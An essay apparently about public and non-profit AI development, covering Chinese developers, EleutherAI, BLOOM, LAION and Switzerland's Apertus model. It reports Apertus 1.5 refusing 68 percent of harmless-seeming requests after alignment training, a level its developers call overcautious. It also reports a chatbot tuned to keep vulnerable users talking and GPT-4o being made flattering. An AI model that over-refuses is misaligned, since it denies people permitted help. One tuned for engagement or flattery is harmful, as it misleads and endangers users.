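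Private ownership gives users only partial protection from government surveillance. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 showed that American intelligence agencies were collecting users' data from Google, Microsoft and other companies. But a company can resist, as Apple did in 2016 when it went to court rather than help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. A government department could hardly have done that. The best answer for defenders of public AI is to release models that people can run on their own computers, so that no conversation reaches the developer. This approach works for small models but much less well for the largest.

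A government that owned a popular chatbot could also slant its answers before an election. Private owners can slant answers too. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on disputed topics. People who disliked that could switch to a competitor, and users of a public chatbot could do the same if it had competitors. So the danger is much greater if the state takes over the whole industry than if it adds one more developer.

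The argument for public control would be stronger if AI became powerful enough to threaten a country. Hart and his co-authors explain why no government should sell its nuclear weapons to a contractor, even under a strict contract. The contractor could threaten to withhold them in an emergency, and the government could not act until the contractor had clearly broken the contract, which might be too late. By contrast, the government can dismiss a general on suspicion. Because this argument is about control, it would apply even to a contractor with no interest in money. But it depends on someone being able to dismiss the government, which would be harder if obedient AI systems had replaced many of its soldiers and officials.

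### What China's private developers show

China offers a partial test of whether private ownership keeps the state out. Private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek develop most of its leading models, and they compete hard. In May 2024, Alibaba cut the price of one model by 97 percent in a price war that DeepSeek helped start.

These companies still work under close political control. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require chatbots offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that could undermine state power. Developers must pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot that could influence public opinion. A state-backed investor owns 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, yet it can appoint one of the three directors. When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the company's chatbot refused to discuss the 1989 killings around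 Tiananmen Square.

The companies were therefore censored even though they were privately owned, but they still innovated and competed on price. The state had less control abroad. DeepSeek had published R1's weights, so the American company Perplexity could retrain the model and release a version that answered questions about Tiananmen.

The test is imperfect because the Chinese state also lends to these companies, buys from them and can punish their owners, so they are less independent than private firms elsewhere. It also doesn't show how well a Chinese public laboratory would have done. But it is evidence against the idea that private ownership alone protects people from political control. Switzerland is close to the opposite case. Public institutions built Apertus, but they published its training data and work under independent courts and an elected parliament. A developer's ability to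 refuse the government probably affects censorship and surveillance more than public or private ownership does.

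## What universities and non-profits built in machine learning before 2024

Universities, charities and public laboratories have a long record in machine learning, including several attempts to build large models. This record is a more direct guide to how non-profits and governments would develop AI than hospitals and prisons are.

### Research before there was a market

A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. The US Navy paid for one of the first, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the late 1950s. In 1986 three academics, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, popularised backpropagation, which works backwards from a network's mistake to calculate how much each connection contributed to it. Developers still use backpropagation to train language models.

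Most researchers lost interest in neural networks around the turn of the century, when simpler methods did just as well on the small datasets of the time. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a non-profit that gets much of its money from governments, began funding a group led by Hinton that included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Companies had supported some earlier work, such as the image-reading networks that LeCun developed at AT&T's Bell Labs and that banks used to read cheques. AT&T could sell a cheque reader, but few companies would pay for decades of work with no product in sight.

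In 2012 Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto trained a network on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games. It won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Google bought their new company a few months later for $44 million. Taxpayers had funded much of the research behind the network but received none of the purchase price directly.

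### Photographs, web pages and proteins

The contest used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that Fei-Fei Li began at Princeton and continued at Stanford. It grew to about 14 million images, which tens of thousands of people labelled through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Every team used the same pictures, so an easier test could not explain the Toronto result.

For text, developers rely heavily on Common Crawl, a non-profit that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007. *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) reports that Common Crawl has collected web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot of around 3 billion pages about once a month. OpenAI took 60 percent of the training mix for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, from a filtered version of this data. Elbaz's family foundation paid nearly all of Common Crawl's costs for 15 years. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic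 gave it $250,000 each, a tiny fraction of what they spend on computing.

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, depended even more on public work. Working out one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Since 1971 scientists have deposited their results in the Protein Data Bank, which began at an American national laboratory with seven structures. It held about 170,000 when DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2. The archive's managers estimate that replacing a structure would cost about $100,000. By that estimate, DeepMind used about $17 billion worth of mostly public research for free.

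DeepMind gave a lot back to the public. It published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021 and, with a European public laboratory, has released more than 200 million predicted protein structures that anyone can use. It was more restrictive with AlphaFold 3 in 2024, withholding the code for six months and barring commercial use of the model. By then its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, had signed drug-discovery deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis that paid $82.5 million up front.

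DeepMind, a well-funded company, made the breakthrough in predicting protein structures before universities did, although they had the same data. About seven months after DeepMind outlined its method, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington published a model that was nearly as accurate, so DeepMind had no secret that kept academics from following.

### Free software from universities, then from companies

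Academics also wrote software tools for machine learning. Theano, from the University of Montreal, automatically computed the derivatives needed for backpropagation from formulas that researchers wrote. Torch came from a Swiss research institute, and Yangqing Jia wrote Caffe as a doctoral student at Berkeley. Scikit-learn, a collection of simpler methods that data analysts still use daily, began in 2007 as a summer project with a stipend from Google. Inria, France's national computing institute, took it over in 2010.

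Google released its own free tool, TensorFlow, in 2015, and Facebook followed with PyTorch, which reused parts of Torch. The Montreal group stopped developing Theano in 2017 because companies could assign far more engineers to similar tools. That year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models. They built it around attention, a technique that academics in Montreal had introduced in 2014.

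Openness did not require a non-profit, because companies had good reasons to share their work. Outsiders improved their software, new recruits already knew how to use it, and many researchers would not take a job that stopped them from publishing. Giving away PyTorch also did not reduce Facebook's advertising revenue. Companies had less reason to share once the models became the product. In 2025, the developers of 80 out of 95 notable models did not release their training code, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

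### EleutherAI's volunteers

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao started EleutherAI in July 2020 as a group on the chat service Discord. They wanted to reproduce GPT-3, which outsiders could use only through OpenAI. Phang, Bradley and colleagues recall in *EleutherAI* (2022) that most early members were programmers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. Anyone could read the discussions and join in.

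The group first assembled the Pile, 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron, and Books3, a collection of pirated books. Volunteers then trained a series of increasingly large models, at first on chips that Google lent to researchers.

For their largest, GPT-NeoX-20B, the cloud company CoreWeave supplied 96 Nvidia processors. A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a model is

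operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

GPT-NeoX-20B has 20 billion parameters and processed about 472 billion tokens in training, which works out to 5.7 × 10²² operations. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and processed 300 billion tokens, which works out to 3.2 × 10²³ operations, more than five times as many.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) report in *GPT-NeoX-20B* that they took most of their training settings from OpenAI's published ones because they could not afford to test alternatives. They also noticed a mistake in their code too late to start again, although small experiments later suggested that it did no harm. Their model still beat a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on 22 of 32 tests and lost on four. When EleutherAI released it in February 2022, it was the largest English language model that anyone could download.

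EleutherAI's most original contribution was probably Pythia, a set of 16 models designed for studying how models learn (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023). The models have between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, and EleutherAI trained them on publicly available text in a fixed order. It saved each model 154 times during training, so that anyone could check what text the model had been trained on by a given point and what it could do.

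They ran three experiments themselves, none of which outsiders could have run on GPT-3. In the first, they changed most of the pronouns in the text to feminine ones and repeated the last part of training, and the models then showed less gender bias on a test. In the second, they found that models were about equally likely to memorise a passage wherever it came in training, so a developer can't protect private text by using it early. In the third, they found that, from nearly halfway through training, the larger models did better on questions whose terms appeared more often in the training text.

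Companies also used EleutherAI's work. Microsoft and Nvidia trained a 530-billion-parameter model partly on the Pile, and Meta used it to train OPT, its copy of GPT-3. The Israeli company AI21 Labs did not say outright that it had trained its Jurassic-1 model on the Pile, but Biderman and colleagues got the model to reproduce passages from it, and the developers then confirmed its use privately. Databricks, an American software company, built its Dolly chatbot on Pythia.

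Depending on volunteers had drawbacks. Phang and colleagues describe volunteers who lost interest or delivered late, and richer laboratories that could take an idea from the public chat and publish first. In 2023 EleutherAI became a non-profit institute with paid staff. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists Stability AI, Hugging Face, CoreWeave and the design company Canva among its funders. Leahy and Black had left to found a company, and Gao had joined OpenAI.

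EleutherAI now has 15 staff and counts more than 100 million downloads of its models. It has stopped trying to match the biggest laboratories and mostly studies how models learn and how to make open models safer. Its director, Stella Biderman, still has to reassure foundations that ask, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?", according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025).

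### A French supercomputer and 1,200 people

BLOOM was a more official effort. The company Hugging Face and a group of French academics won time on Jean Zay, a state-owned supercomputer near Paris. They called the project BigScience and invited others to join. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) report in *BLOOM* that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered and several hundred contributed directly.

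The participants divided into 30 working groups and chose their data with unusual care. Any three fluent speakers could add a language if they agreed to choose its sources, and the final model covered 46 languages. The organisers asked some publishers, including the newspaper Le Monde, for permission. They could legally and safely redistribute only 223 of the 498 datasets they used. People could not select enough training text by hand, so 38 percent of the text came from a general scrape of Common Crawl.

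Training took three and a half months on 384 Nvidia processors and used 1.08 million processor-hours. Renting them at $3 per processor-hour would have cost $3.2 million, close to BigScience's estimate of €3 million for the grant.

BLOOM roughly matched the original GPT-3, then two years old, on English tests, but trailed OpenAI's newer version. It solved 15.5 percent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt. GPT-NeoX-20B, about a ninth of its size, solved 15.4 percent, and a model OpenAI had trained specifically on code solved 28.8 percent. BLOOM's strength was languages that companies had neglected. It translated Swahili into English better than a small specialised model from Meta, scoring 37.4 against 30.4, but it could hardly translate Yoruba.

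Bad timing explains part of this. While BLOOM was in training, DeepMind researchers published their rule that a model needs 20 tokens per parameter. BLOOM had about two. By that rule, the best model for a given amount of computation satisfies

operations = 6 × N × 20N = 120N²,

where N is the number of parameters. BLOOM's 3.9 × 10²³ operations would have been better spent on a model with 57 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, three times as much text as BigScience had collected. GPT-3 and OPT had the same flaw, so public funding was not to blame. But a company could apply the lesson to its next model within months, while BigScience had one grant and had nearly used it up.

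BLOOM let outsiders examine a model as large as GPT-3, provided they had the equipment. At two bytes per parameter, it takes up 352 gigabytes, so running it requires at least five of the processors that BigScience used. Meta gave researchers its first Llama models in February 2023. One with 13 billion parameters beat GPT-3 on most tests, and many researchers switched to Llama. Bloomberg, the financial data company, based the design of BloombergGPT on BLOOM and trained it partly on the Pile, but never released the model.

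### How volunteers collected 5.85 billion images

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption fits a picture. It did not release the 400 million pairs of pictures and captions that CLIP was trained on. Christoph Schuhmann, a German schoolteacher, started the non-profit LAION with other volunteers, and it set out to build a public replacement for that dataset.

Web pages often include a short description of each image for blind readers. The volunteers searched Common Crawl for images with such descriptions and downloaded them with about 300 cheap rented computers. Each one handled 10,000 links in 10 to 15 minutes, so 50 billion images would take four to six months. They then used CLIP to turn each picture and each description into a list of numbers, u and v, and calculated

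similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

For English, they kept a pair only if the result was at least 0.28. This removed about 90 percent of the images.

Schuhmann and colleagues tested the collection by training their own versions of CLIP on a German public supercomputer. Their version of OpenAI's large model recognised 75.2 percent of ImageNet's pictures, compared with 75.6 percent for the original. On a harder set of household photographs, it recognised 65.5 percent, compared with 69.0 percent for the original. Researchers outside OpenAI could now study how such a model depends on its training data.

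Companies could also use the data. Google trained its image generator Imagen partly on an earlier LAION collection. Stability AI, a LAION donor, paid for the computing behind Stable Diffusion, a generator that began in a university laboratory in Munich. LAION had strongly recommended its collection for academic research only, because nobody had checked it thoroughly, but the recommendation had no legal force. Investigators later found abuse images in the collection.

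Some critics call this arrangement data laundering, because a company can pay a non-profit to collect material under legal exceptions for research and then use the result commercially. A 2024 ruling in Hamburg gave them some support. The court dismissed a photographer's lawsuit against LAION because German law lets non-commercial researchers copy images for analysis, and it did not think it mattered that companies could also use the dataset. LAION's non-profit purpose therefore protected its collection of the images, even though much of the money from them went to others.

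### Why industry took the lead

The main reason was the cost of computing. The table uses the rule of thumb for training computation, except for GPT-4, where it uses an estimate by Epoch AI.

| Model | Developer | Year | Computation (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | 1 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI | 2022 | 0.18 |
| BLOOM | BigScience | 2022 | 1.2 |
| Pythia (largest) | EleutherAI | 2023 | 0.07 |
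| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | about 67 |

BLOOM, trained on a national supercomputer, caught up with a model from two years earlier. Less than a year later, OpenAI released a model trained with more than 50 times as much computation. Training it cost over $100 million, more than 30 times BigScience's grant.

In a 2023 paper in the journal Science, summarized by MIT Sloan, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson found that companies produced 11 percent of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96 percent in 2021. By 2021, companies' image recognition models were on average 29 times as big as academic ones. On 20 standard tests, companies held the best result, alone or with a university, 62 percent of the time before 2017 and 91 percent of the time from 2020.

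AI researchers also moved from universities to companies. In 2004, 21 percent of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry, and by 2020 almost 70 percent did. By then, companies were hiring eight times as many AI professors away from universities as in 2006. Higher pay was surely part of the attraction, and so was equipment. On Canada's national research computers, demand for graphics processors rose 25-fold after 2013, and the system could meet only a fifth of it.

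Large training runs also need engineers to keep the machines running. While BLOOM was being trained, one or two processors failed each week, and a software fault stopped training for hours. Universities usually hire people to write papers, and few academic groups have staff who specialise in this kind of repair.

Ahmed and colleagues compare the $1.5 billion that American civilian agencies allocated to AI in 2021 with more than $340 billion from industry worldwide. The gap is enormous, but the comparison exaggerates it by setting one government against the companies of every country and by counting much corporate money that was not spent on research. *Who is leading in AI* (2023), citing a 2022 paper by Klinger and colleagues, reports that papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as those without.

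Industry has kept its lead. Companies made 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, universities made one, and five were joint projects. Epoch AI picks the models by hand, partly for advancing the state of the art, so the count reflects the leading edge more than research as a whole. Since 2014, Google has produced 191 notable models, while Stanford and Tsinghua, the most productive universities, have produced 26 each.

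None of this shows that academics would do worse with the same money. Governments have paid for expensive science before, such as the particle collider at CERN, which cost several billion dollars. They could have bought a hundred times as much computing for AI as they did, but mostly chose not to. Defenders of markets can fairly answer that this supports their case, since investors paid for GPT-4 in the hope of profit when hardly any government was willing to spend that much on a chatbot.

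### Who subsidised whom

A critic of capitalism could describe this history as public investment followed by private profit. Isomorphic signed deals that drew on protein structures taxpayers had paid for. Bloomberg used the Pile, which volunteers assembled, for a product that those volunteers can't examine. Google hired PhDs whom universities had trained, and Teven Le Scao, the first-named contributor to BLOOM, later worked at the French company Mistral.

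However, a dataset remains just as useful to others after a company trains on it, as the Pile did for a student in Nairobi after Microsoft used it. If the Protein Data Bank had charged for access, it might have earned something from DeepMind, but it would have shut out many academics. The public also gained from what companies did with its data, including DeepMind's free protein structure predictions. The complaint that companies profited from public data is more convincing where a company kept both the money and the model.

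Companies also subsidized non-profit projects. Google lent EleutherAI chips, CoreWeave supplied the group's largest cluster, and LAION relied on OpenAI's free model to filter its images cheaply. The work with EleutherAI showed that CoreWeave could run large AI jobs, and CoreWeave went public in 2025. By 2022, none of EleutherAI, LAION and BigScience was independent of companies. BigScience came closest because the French state owned its computer, but a company had helped start the project.

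The non-profits may have made companies more open. Shivanshu Purohit of EleutherAI told The NonProfit Times that researchers elsewhere found it easier to persuade their executives to release work once they could point to EleutherAI's good publicity. He has an interest in crediting EleutherAI, and Meta had its own commercial reasons to release Llama. But Meta built OPT as a deliberate copy of GPT-3 and shared it with researchers in 2022, after EleutherAI had shown for two years that people wanted such a copy.

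Public datasets also allow scrutiny that company promises can't replace. Some companies warn that their models contain too much information about weapons or malware. *The Common Pile v0.1*, EleutherAI's announcement of its openly licensed successor to the Pile, points out that none of these companies has disclosed how it filtered such material out of its training data.

### Harmless, or just small?

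These projects ran no advertisements, sold no subscriptions and did not use users' approval to train their models. But they also had few users to exploit. BLOOM's trial service received about 13,000 requests a day in 2022, while ChatGPT received about 2.5 billion a day in 2025, nearly 200,000 times as many. A model with so few users can't displace many workers or mislead many voters, whatever its owner intends.

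Where size mattered less, non-profits did not do clearly better than companies. In a Stanford comparison of language models, BLOOM was among the best for fairness, average for bias and slightly more toxic than average in English, despite its ethical charter and hundreds of volunteers. EleutherAI and LAION also had no shareholders, but EleutherAI redistributed Books3 and LAION missed the abuse images in its dataset.

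Free models also cause harm that their developers don't control. In 2022 a YouTuber retrained GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from EleutherAI, on posts from an extremist internet forum and had it post thousands of messages there. Black and colleagues had anticipated this kind of misuse, but argued that safety researchers needed access and that companies and governments rich enough to train such models were far more likely to do large-scale harm than a random individual. That judgement was reasonable for the weak models of 2022, but it becomes harder to defend as free models improve, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. BigScience tried to limit the risk by banning 13 kinds of use in BLOOM's licence, but it couldn't see what people did on their own computers.

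The best evidence for the ownership argument is how Chai, an American start-up, used GPT-J in a chatbot app. Its researchers reported in 2023 that they had trained a second model to predict which replies would keep people talking, and used it to choose GPT-J's answers. The number of users who came back rose by more than 30 percent. That March a Belgian newspaper reported that a man had killed himself after six weeks of conversations with a chatbot on the app. His widow blamed the chatbot, though nobody can establish how much it contributed.

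EleutherAI had released the same model without training it to hold people's attention. Chai added that training because it earned money when people stayed. This is close to the comparison the counterfactual test requires, and it suggests that a commercial owner can make a model more dangerous to vulnerable users. But EleutherAI had no app and no running costs to cover from subscriptions, so its record doesn't show what it would have done with millions of users of its own.

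## Public and non-profit language models in use today

BigScience trained one large model with one grant, whereas Switzerland's public universities have already upgraded their model, Apertus, once and plan to replace it in 2027. Apertus is probably the best current test of whether a public developer can offer a real alternative to a company's model.

### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and released it on 2 September 2025. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages. By the usual rule of thumb, that took

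6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is 20 times as much computation as GPT-3 but less than a third of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from 2023.

The final training run used about 6 million processor-hours on Alps, a supercomputer with nearly 11,000 Nvidia chips, and experiments may have raised the total to 10 million. Sanders and Schneier estimate the cost at $36 million to $100 million, based on $6 to $10 an hour. That may be too high, since the $3 hourly rate used above for BLOOM would put the cost at $18 million to $30 million. About 20 researchers also spent much of six months on the project, and some 80 others contributed less time.

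Goldstein and Salib roughly estimate that training GPT-5, which came out a month before Apertus, cost $1 billion. Spending has grown a lot since then. Anthropic spent $34.5 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or about $126 million a day, so even the highest estimate for Apertus would have covered only 19 hours of Anthropic's spending. Anthropic's total also includes salaries, several models and the cost of serving customers, so it is not the cost of one training run.

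The Swiss team took unusual care over its data. Website owners can tell crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but many added AI crawlers to it only after developers had copied their pages. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Apertus* that they checked the biggest websites' files as they stood in January 2025. If a site had opted out, they removed its pages from crawls going back to 2013. This removed about 8 percent of their English text and 4 percent of the rest. Sanders and Schneier put the removals at more than 2.5 million documents, but that must be only part of the total, because each document would have to be as long as a book for so few to make up 8 percent.

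The team also made it harder for the model to reproduce its training text. It left about one token in 50 out of the training score, and left out the same tokens each time a passage was repeated, so the model never learned a passage in full. To test this, the team inserted extracts from old books into the training text up to 128 times each, and the model still did not reproduce them word for word.

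A company could do all of this too, although Sanders and Schneier know of no other developer that applies opt-outs so thoroughly. Some companies now buy licences for part of their data, in a market worth about a billion dollars, whereas the Apertus team has no apparent plans to pay authors.

### Test scores in 2025 and 2026

The first Apertus was weak for its time. It scored 69.6 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, while GPT-5 scored more than 92 percent. Sanders and Schneier compare it to GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in 2022. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that builds products on Apertus, estimated that it was two years behind the best American models, according to Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026).

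In July 2026 the team released version 1.5, which can also process images and speech and can reason step by step before it answers. They made it by training the existing 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens. The table gives percentage scores from their technical report, *Apertus 1.5*, with step-by-step reasoning switched off for every model.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Developer | General knowledge | Following instructions | Mathematics | Programming | Questions about Switzerland |
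|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.0 (70) | Swiss public institutions | 70 | 65 | 34 | 47 | 67 |
| Apertus 1.5 (70) | Swiss public institutions | 77 | 88 | 64 | 70 | 70 |
| OLMo 3.1 (32) | Allen Institute (non-profit) | 80 | 87 | 80 | 87 | 61 |
| K2-V2 (70) | State-funded university in Abu Dhabi | 88 | 31 | 86 | 75 | 71 |
| Llama 3.3 (70) | Meta | 88 | 90 | 75 | 85 | 74 |
| Gemma 4 (31) | Google | 91 | 91 | 96 | 92 | 78 |

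Apertus 1.5 is a big improvement on the first version, especially in mathematics and following instructions. But Gemma 4, which anyone can download, scores higher on every measure compared, with less than half as many parameters, and even answers questions about Switzerland more accurately. Llama 3.3, which Meta released nine months before the first Apertus, also scores higher than Apertus 1.5 on every measure.

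Public ownership can't explain the whole gap, because K2-V2 is also publicly funded, with open training data and as many parameters as Apertus, yet it does far better in general knowledge and mathematics. Its poor score for following instructions may come from switching off the reasoning it relies on.

Apertus does best where companies have little to gain. Romansh, one of Switzerland's four national languages, has only about 60,000 speakers. Bilingual judges rated translations from German into one variety of Romansh without knowing which model had produced them. The small version of Apertus 1.5 scored 77 out of 100, while a small model from the French company Mistral scored zero. The judges were the developers and their professional contacts, but bias is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

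The new version's large model gave false answers to 60 percent of short factual questions, compared with 54 percent for its predecessor. It was better at recognising questions about things that don't exist, declining to answer 88 percent of those about invented names, up from 62 percent. *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* (Ibrahim, 2025) reports that the first Apertus also reproduced the biases of large commercial systems, which isn't surprising because it learned from much the same web pages.

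For about two weeks during the training of version 1.5, another project needed all of Alps, the team's shared computer, so Apertus could train only at night and on weekends. The team also ended the large model's training before using all the planned images and audio. As a result, the large model does worse than the small one on several tests with images.

### A trial on Zurich's city chatbot

Tests on real questions are useful because benchmarks can mislead. The Zurich agency Liip runs two versions of a chatbot that answers questions using the city's official web pages, one with Apertus and one with an OpenAI model. Liip's *Apertus 1.5 first impressions from using Switzerland's updated AI model* (2026) reports that an automated scorer rated 40 percent of answers from the first Apertus as good, and 59 percent of those from version 1.5. Over roughly the same period, Liip replaced GPT-4o-mini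 with GPT-5.6 Luna in the OpenAI version, which improved from 70 to 87 percent.

Liip also asked both new models the same 20 questions. Luna gave the better answer to six and Apertus to two, and they tied on the other 12. Apertus refused to name the mayor because the search software had not found the right page, while its predecessor had named the previous mayor.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to Apertus because its version of the chatbot uses different search software and gets half as much source text with each question. Liip limited the text because Apertus costs about four times as much per token as Luna.

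That price may be a bigger problem than the quality of the answers. Apertus is free to download, but somebody has to pay for the computers that run it, and it uses all 70 billion parameters for every token. OpenAI doesn't publish Luna's size, but Luna is the smallest model in its family, and OpenAI has enough customers to keep its machines busy.

### OLMo, SEA-LION and ALIA

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in Seattle in 2014, relies on Google and Nvidia for computing rather than on a national supercomputer. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation pledged $75 million towards its open models, and Nvidia pledged $77 million in cash and equipment.

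The Allen Institute's OLMo models are among the strongest whose training data anyone can inspect. With reasoning switched on, OLMo 3.1 solved 79 percent of the problems in AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, compared with 22 percent for the large Apertus 1.5. OLMo is weaker in languages other than English. On a multilingual test of general knowledge, the small OLMo 3 scored 46 percent and the small Apertus 59 percent. The Allen Institute's reliance on corporate donors hasn't made its models less open, but Google or Nvidia could at any time reduce the computing they provide.

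AI Singapore, a government programme, develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. It trained the first versions from scratch in 2023 on text it had permission to use. These models were small, and it later switched to adapting much stronger ones from Google and Alibaba. In 2026 it added a version based on Apertus, so it no longer depends on companies for every version, although it still depends on models built by others. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data went into a model, but that full openness rules out some data and so lowers performance.

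Spain took a similar approach to Switzerland's. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center trained ALIA on a public machine to handle Catalan, Basque and Galician as well as Spanish. The first release, in January 2025, was not well received, and a version better trained to follow instructions came out that December. In February 2026, Sanders and Schneier still considered Apertus the most advanced public model. Spain's experience suggests that developers need both a public supercomputer and the further work of turning a base model into one people can talk to.

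### How people reach these models, and how many do

Few people own a computer that can run a model with 70 billion parameters. The Public AI Inference Utility, a project of the non-profit Metagov, offers Apertus free through a website and sells software developers access at a low price. Its organisers compare it to a public library. The Mozilla Foundation and others fund it, and Amazon, the Swiss supercomputing centre and public programmes in Australia, Germany and Singapore have donated computing.

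Donations may not last, so the Utility has said it will explore subscriptions and advertising. A non-profit that offers a publicly built model could therefore run advertisements for the same reason as OpenAI.

Current AI is a partnership that governments, foundations and companies launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years, about as much as Anthropic spends in 20 days. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes the partnership's first product, Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot that contributors built on Apertus in seven weeks. Alpha Chat doesn't pose as a person or encourage people to keep talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have used and lets them delete all their data with one click.

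Supporters of the ownership argument expect an owner without shareholders to make choices like these. Such choices are also easy to make in a prototype that doesn't have to cover its costs with revenue from users. Neither Current AI nor EPFL has said how many people use the prototype.

There is also little data on how much people use Apertus. Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) says the Utility set aside 115,000 processor-hours for the model's first month, enough to run 160 processors day and night, but this measures capacity rather than use. By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus from Hugging Face more than four million times. EleutherAI's models have had more than 100 million downloads. Download counts don't measure use either, because one programmer may download a model many times and never use it.

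Oleg Lavrovsky, the community lead for Apertus, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions. The canton of Ticino is moving its automatic translation of official documents to Apertus. Its migration office benefits most, because it handles personal papers in many languages. A news site in Basel uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their positions, according to EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus 1.5*. But apart from its own trial in Zurich, Liip had not used Apertus in any client project by autumn 2026. ChatGPT has more than a billion users a week, so public models have hardly affected what most people use.

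The Apertus team also lacks the feedback that companies get from their customers. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that Proton, a Swiss email company, will share the feedback that users choose to give on its AI assistant. This should help the team find mistakes. But if they train on users' ratings, they could make Apertus more flattering, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

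### Is a weaker public model worth paying for?

In the American debate over health insurance, a "public option" is a government plan that competes with private insurers. Supporters of public AI argue for something similar. They say a public model only has to be good enough, not the best, for companies to lose customers if they charge too much or treat people badly.

For prices, this argument is weakened by the open-weight models that companies already give away. Suppose a law firm values a leading model's work at $10 per document, Gemma's at $8 and Apertus's at $7, and running either free model costs $1 per document. Because of Gemma, the leading developer can charge at most $10 − $8 + $1 = $3. Adding Apertus doesn't lower that limit, because the firm would choose Gemma over Apertus.

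Apertus would matter more if Google, Alibaba and the others stopped releasing their models. The limit would then be $10 − $7 + $1 = $4, compared with $10 if there were no free model. This is a decent argument for public AI as insurance, but the insurance loses value if the public model falls further behind. The argument also assumes that Apertus stays cheap to run, and in Liip's trial it cost more than the company's product.

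A public model can also put pressure on companies. Apertus shows that a developer can train a fairly large model while honouring opt-outs and publishing the training data, so companies can't say this is impossible. They can still argue that it would make their products worse, and Teo's comment supports that argument.

Critics say that few people will choose a weaker model and that the money would do more good elsewhere. Scientists in other fields could have used the ten million processor-hours, which are about a tenth of what Alps could supply in a year. Lavrovsky acknowledges debate about this. A government that mainly wants a chatbot in its own language could copy Singapore and adapt a company's model for much less. Even Ticino could have kept its documents private by running Gemma on its own computers.

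This criticism is convincing if Apertus is meant to compete with ChatGPT, but its developers say it isn't. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, describes it as a trustworthy foundation for others to build on. On that view, the benefits include better Romansh translation, engineers who know how to train large models, and research that is impossible with secret data. For example, Huang and Cai could track sycophancy during Apertus's training because its developers had published the intermediate versions. A few tens of millions of dollars seems a reasonable price for these benefits, at least for a rich country that already owns the computer.

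Keeping up with the leading companies would be harder. Joshua Tan, who works on the Inference Utility, doubts that most countries have the capacity or interest to build a large model alone. Public AI promotes a proposal called "An Airbus for AI", in which several countries would form a leading laboratory from their national laboratories and companies. This laboratory would cost far more than Apertus, and the governments would have to agree on who controls it.

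### Who decides how Apertus behaves

The developers wrote a charter of Swiss values, with eleven articles on matters such as privacy, personal autonomy and sustainability. To train the first version of Apertus to follow it, they asked the model about controversial issues and had Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, score how well each answer fitted the charter. They then trained Apertus to make high-scoring answers more likely.

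After supervised fine-tuning, the large Apertus 1.5 model refused 3 percent of a set of requests that resemble dangerous ones but appear harmless. Reinforcement learning raised the refusal rate to 25 percent, and alignment training then raised it to 68 percent. Some of those requests deserved a refusal, but the developers say the model has become too cautious.

The public had little say in the charter. The team surveyed about 140 Swiss residents and found that, on average, 97 percent agreed with its principles. But agreeing with general principles such as privacy or autonomy is easier than agreeing on what a chatbot should say about immigration. The team says it plans to set up a more democratic process for future versions.

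Taxpayers fund Apertus and public employees lead it, but elected politicians have little say because its scientists didn't want the complications of political input. This makes it harder for a government to slant the model's answers before an election. It also means that voters can't change the model the way they might change the policy of a public water company.

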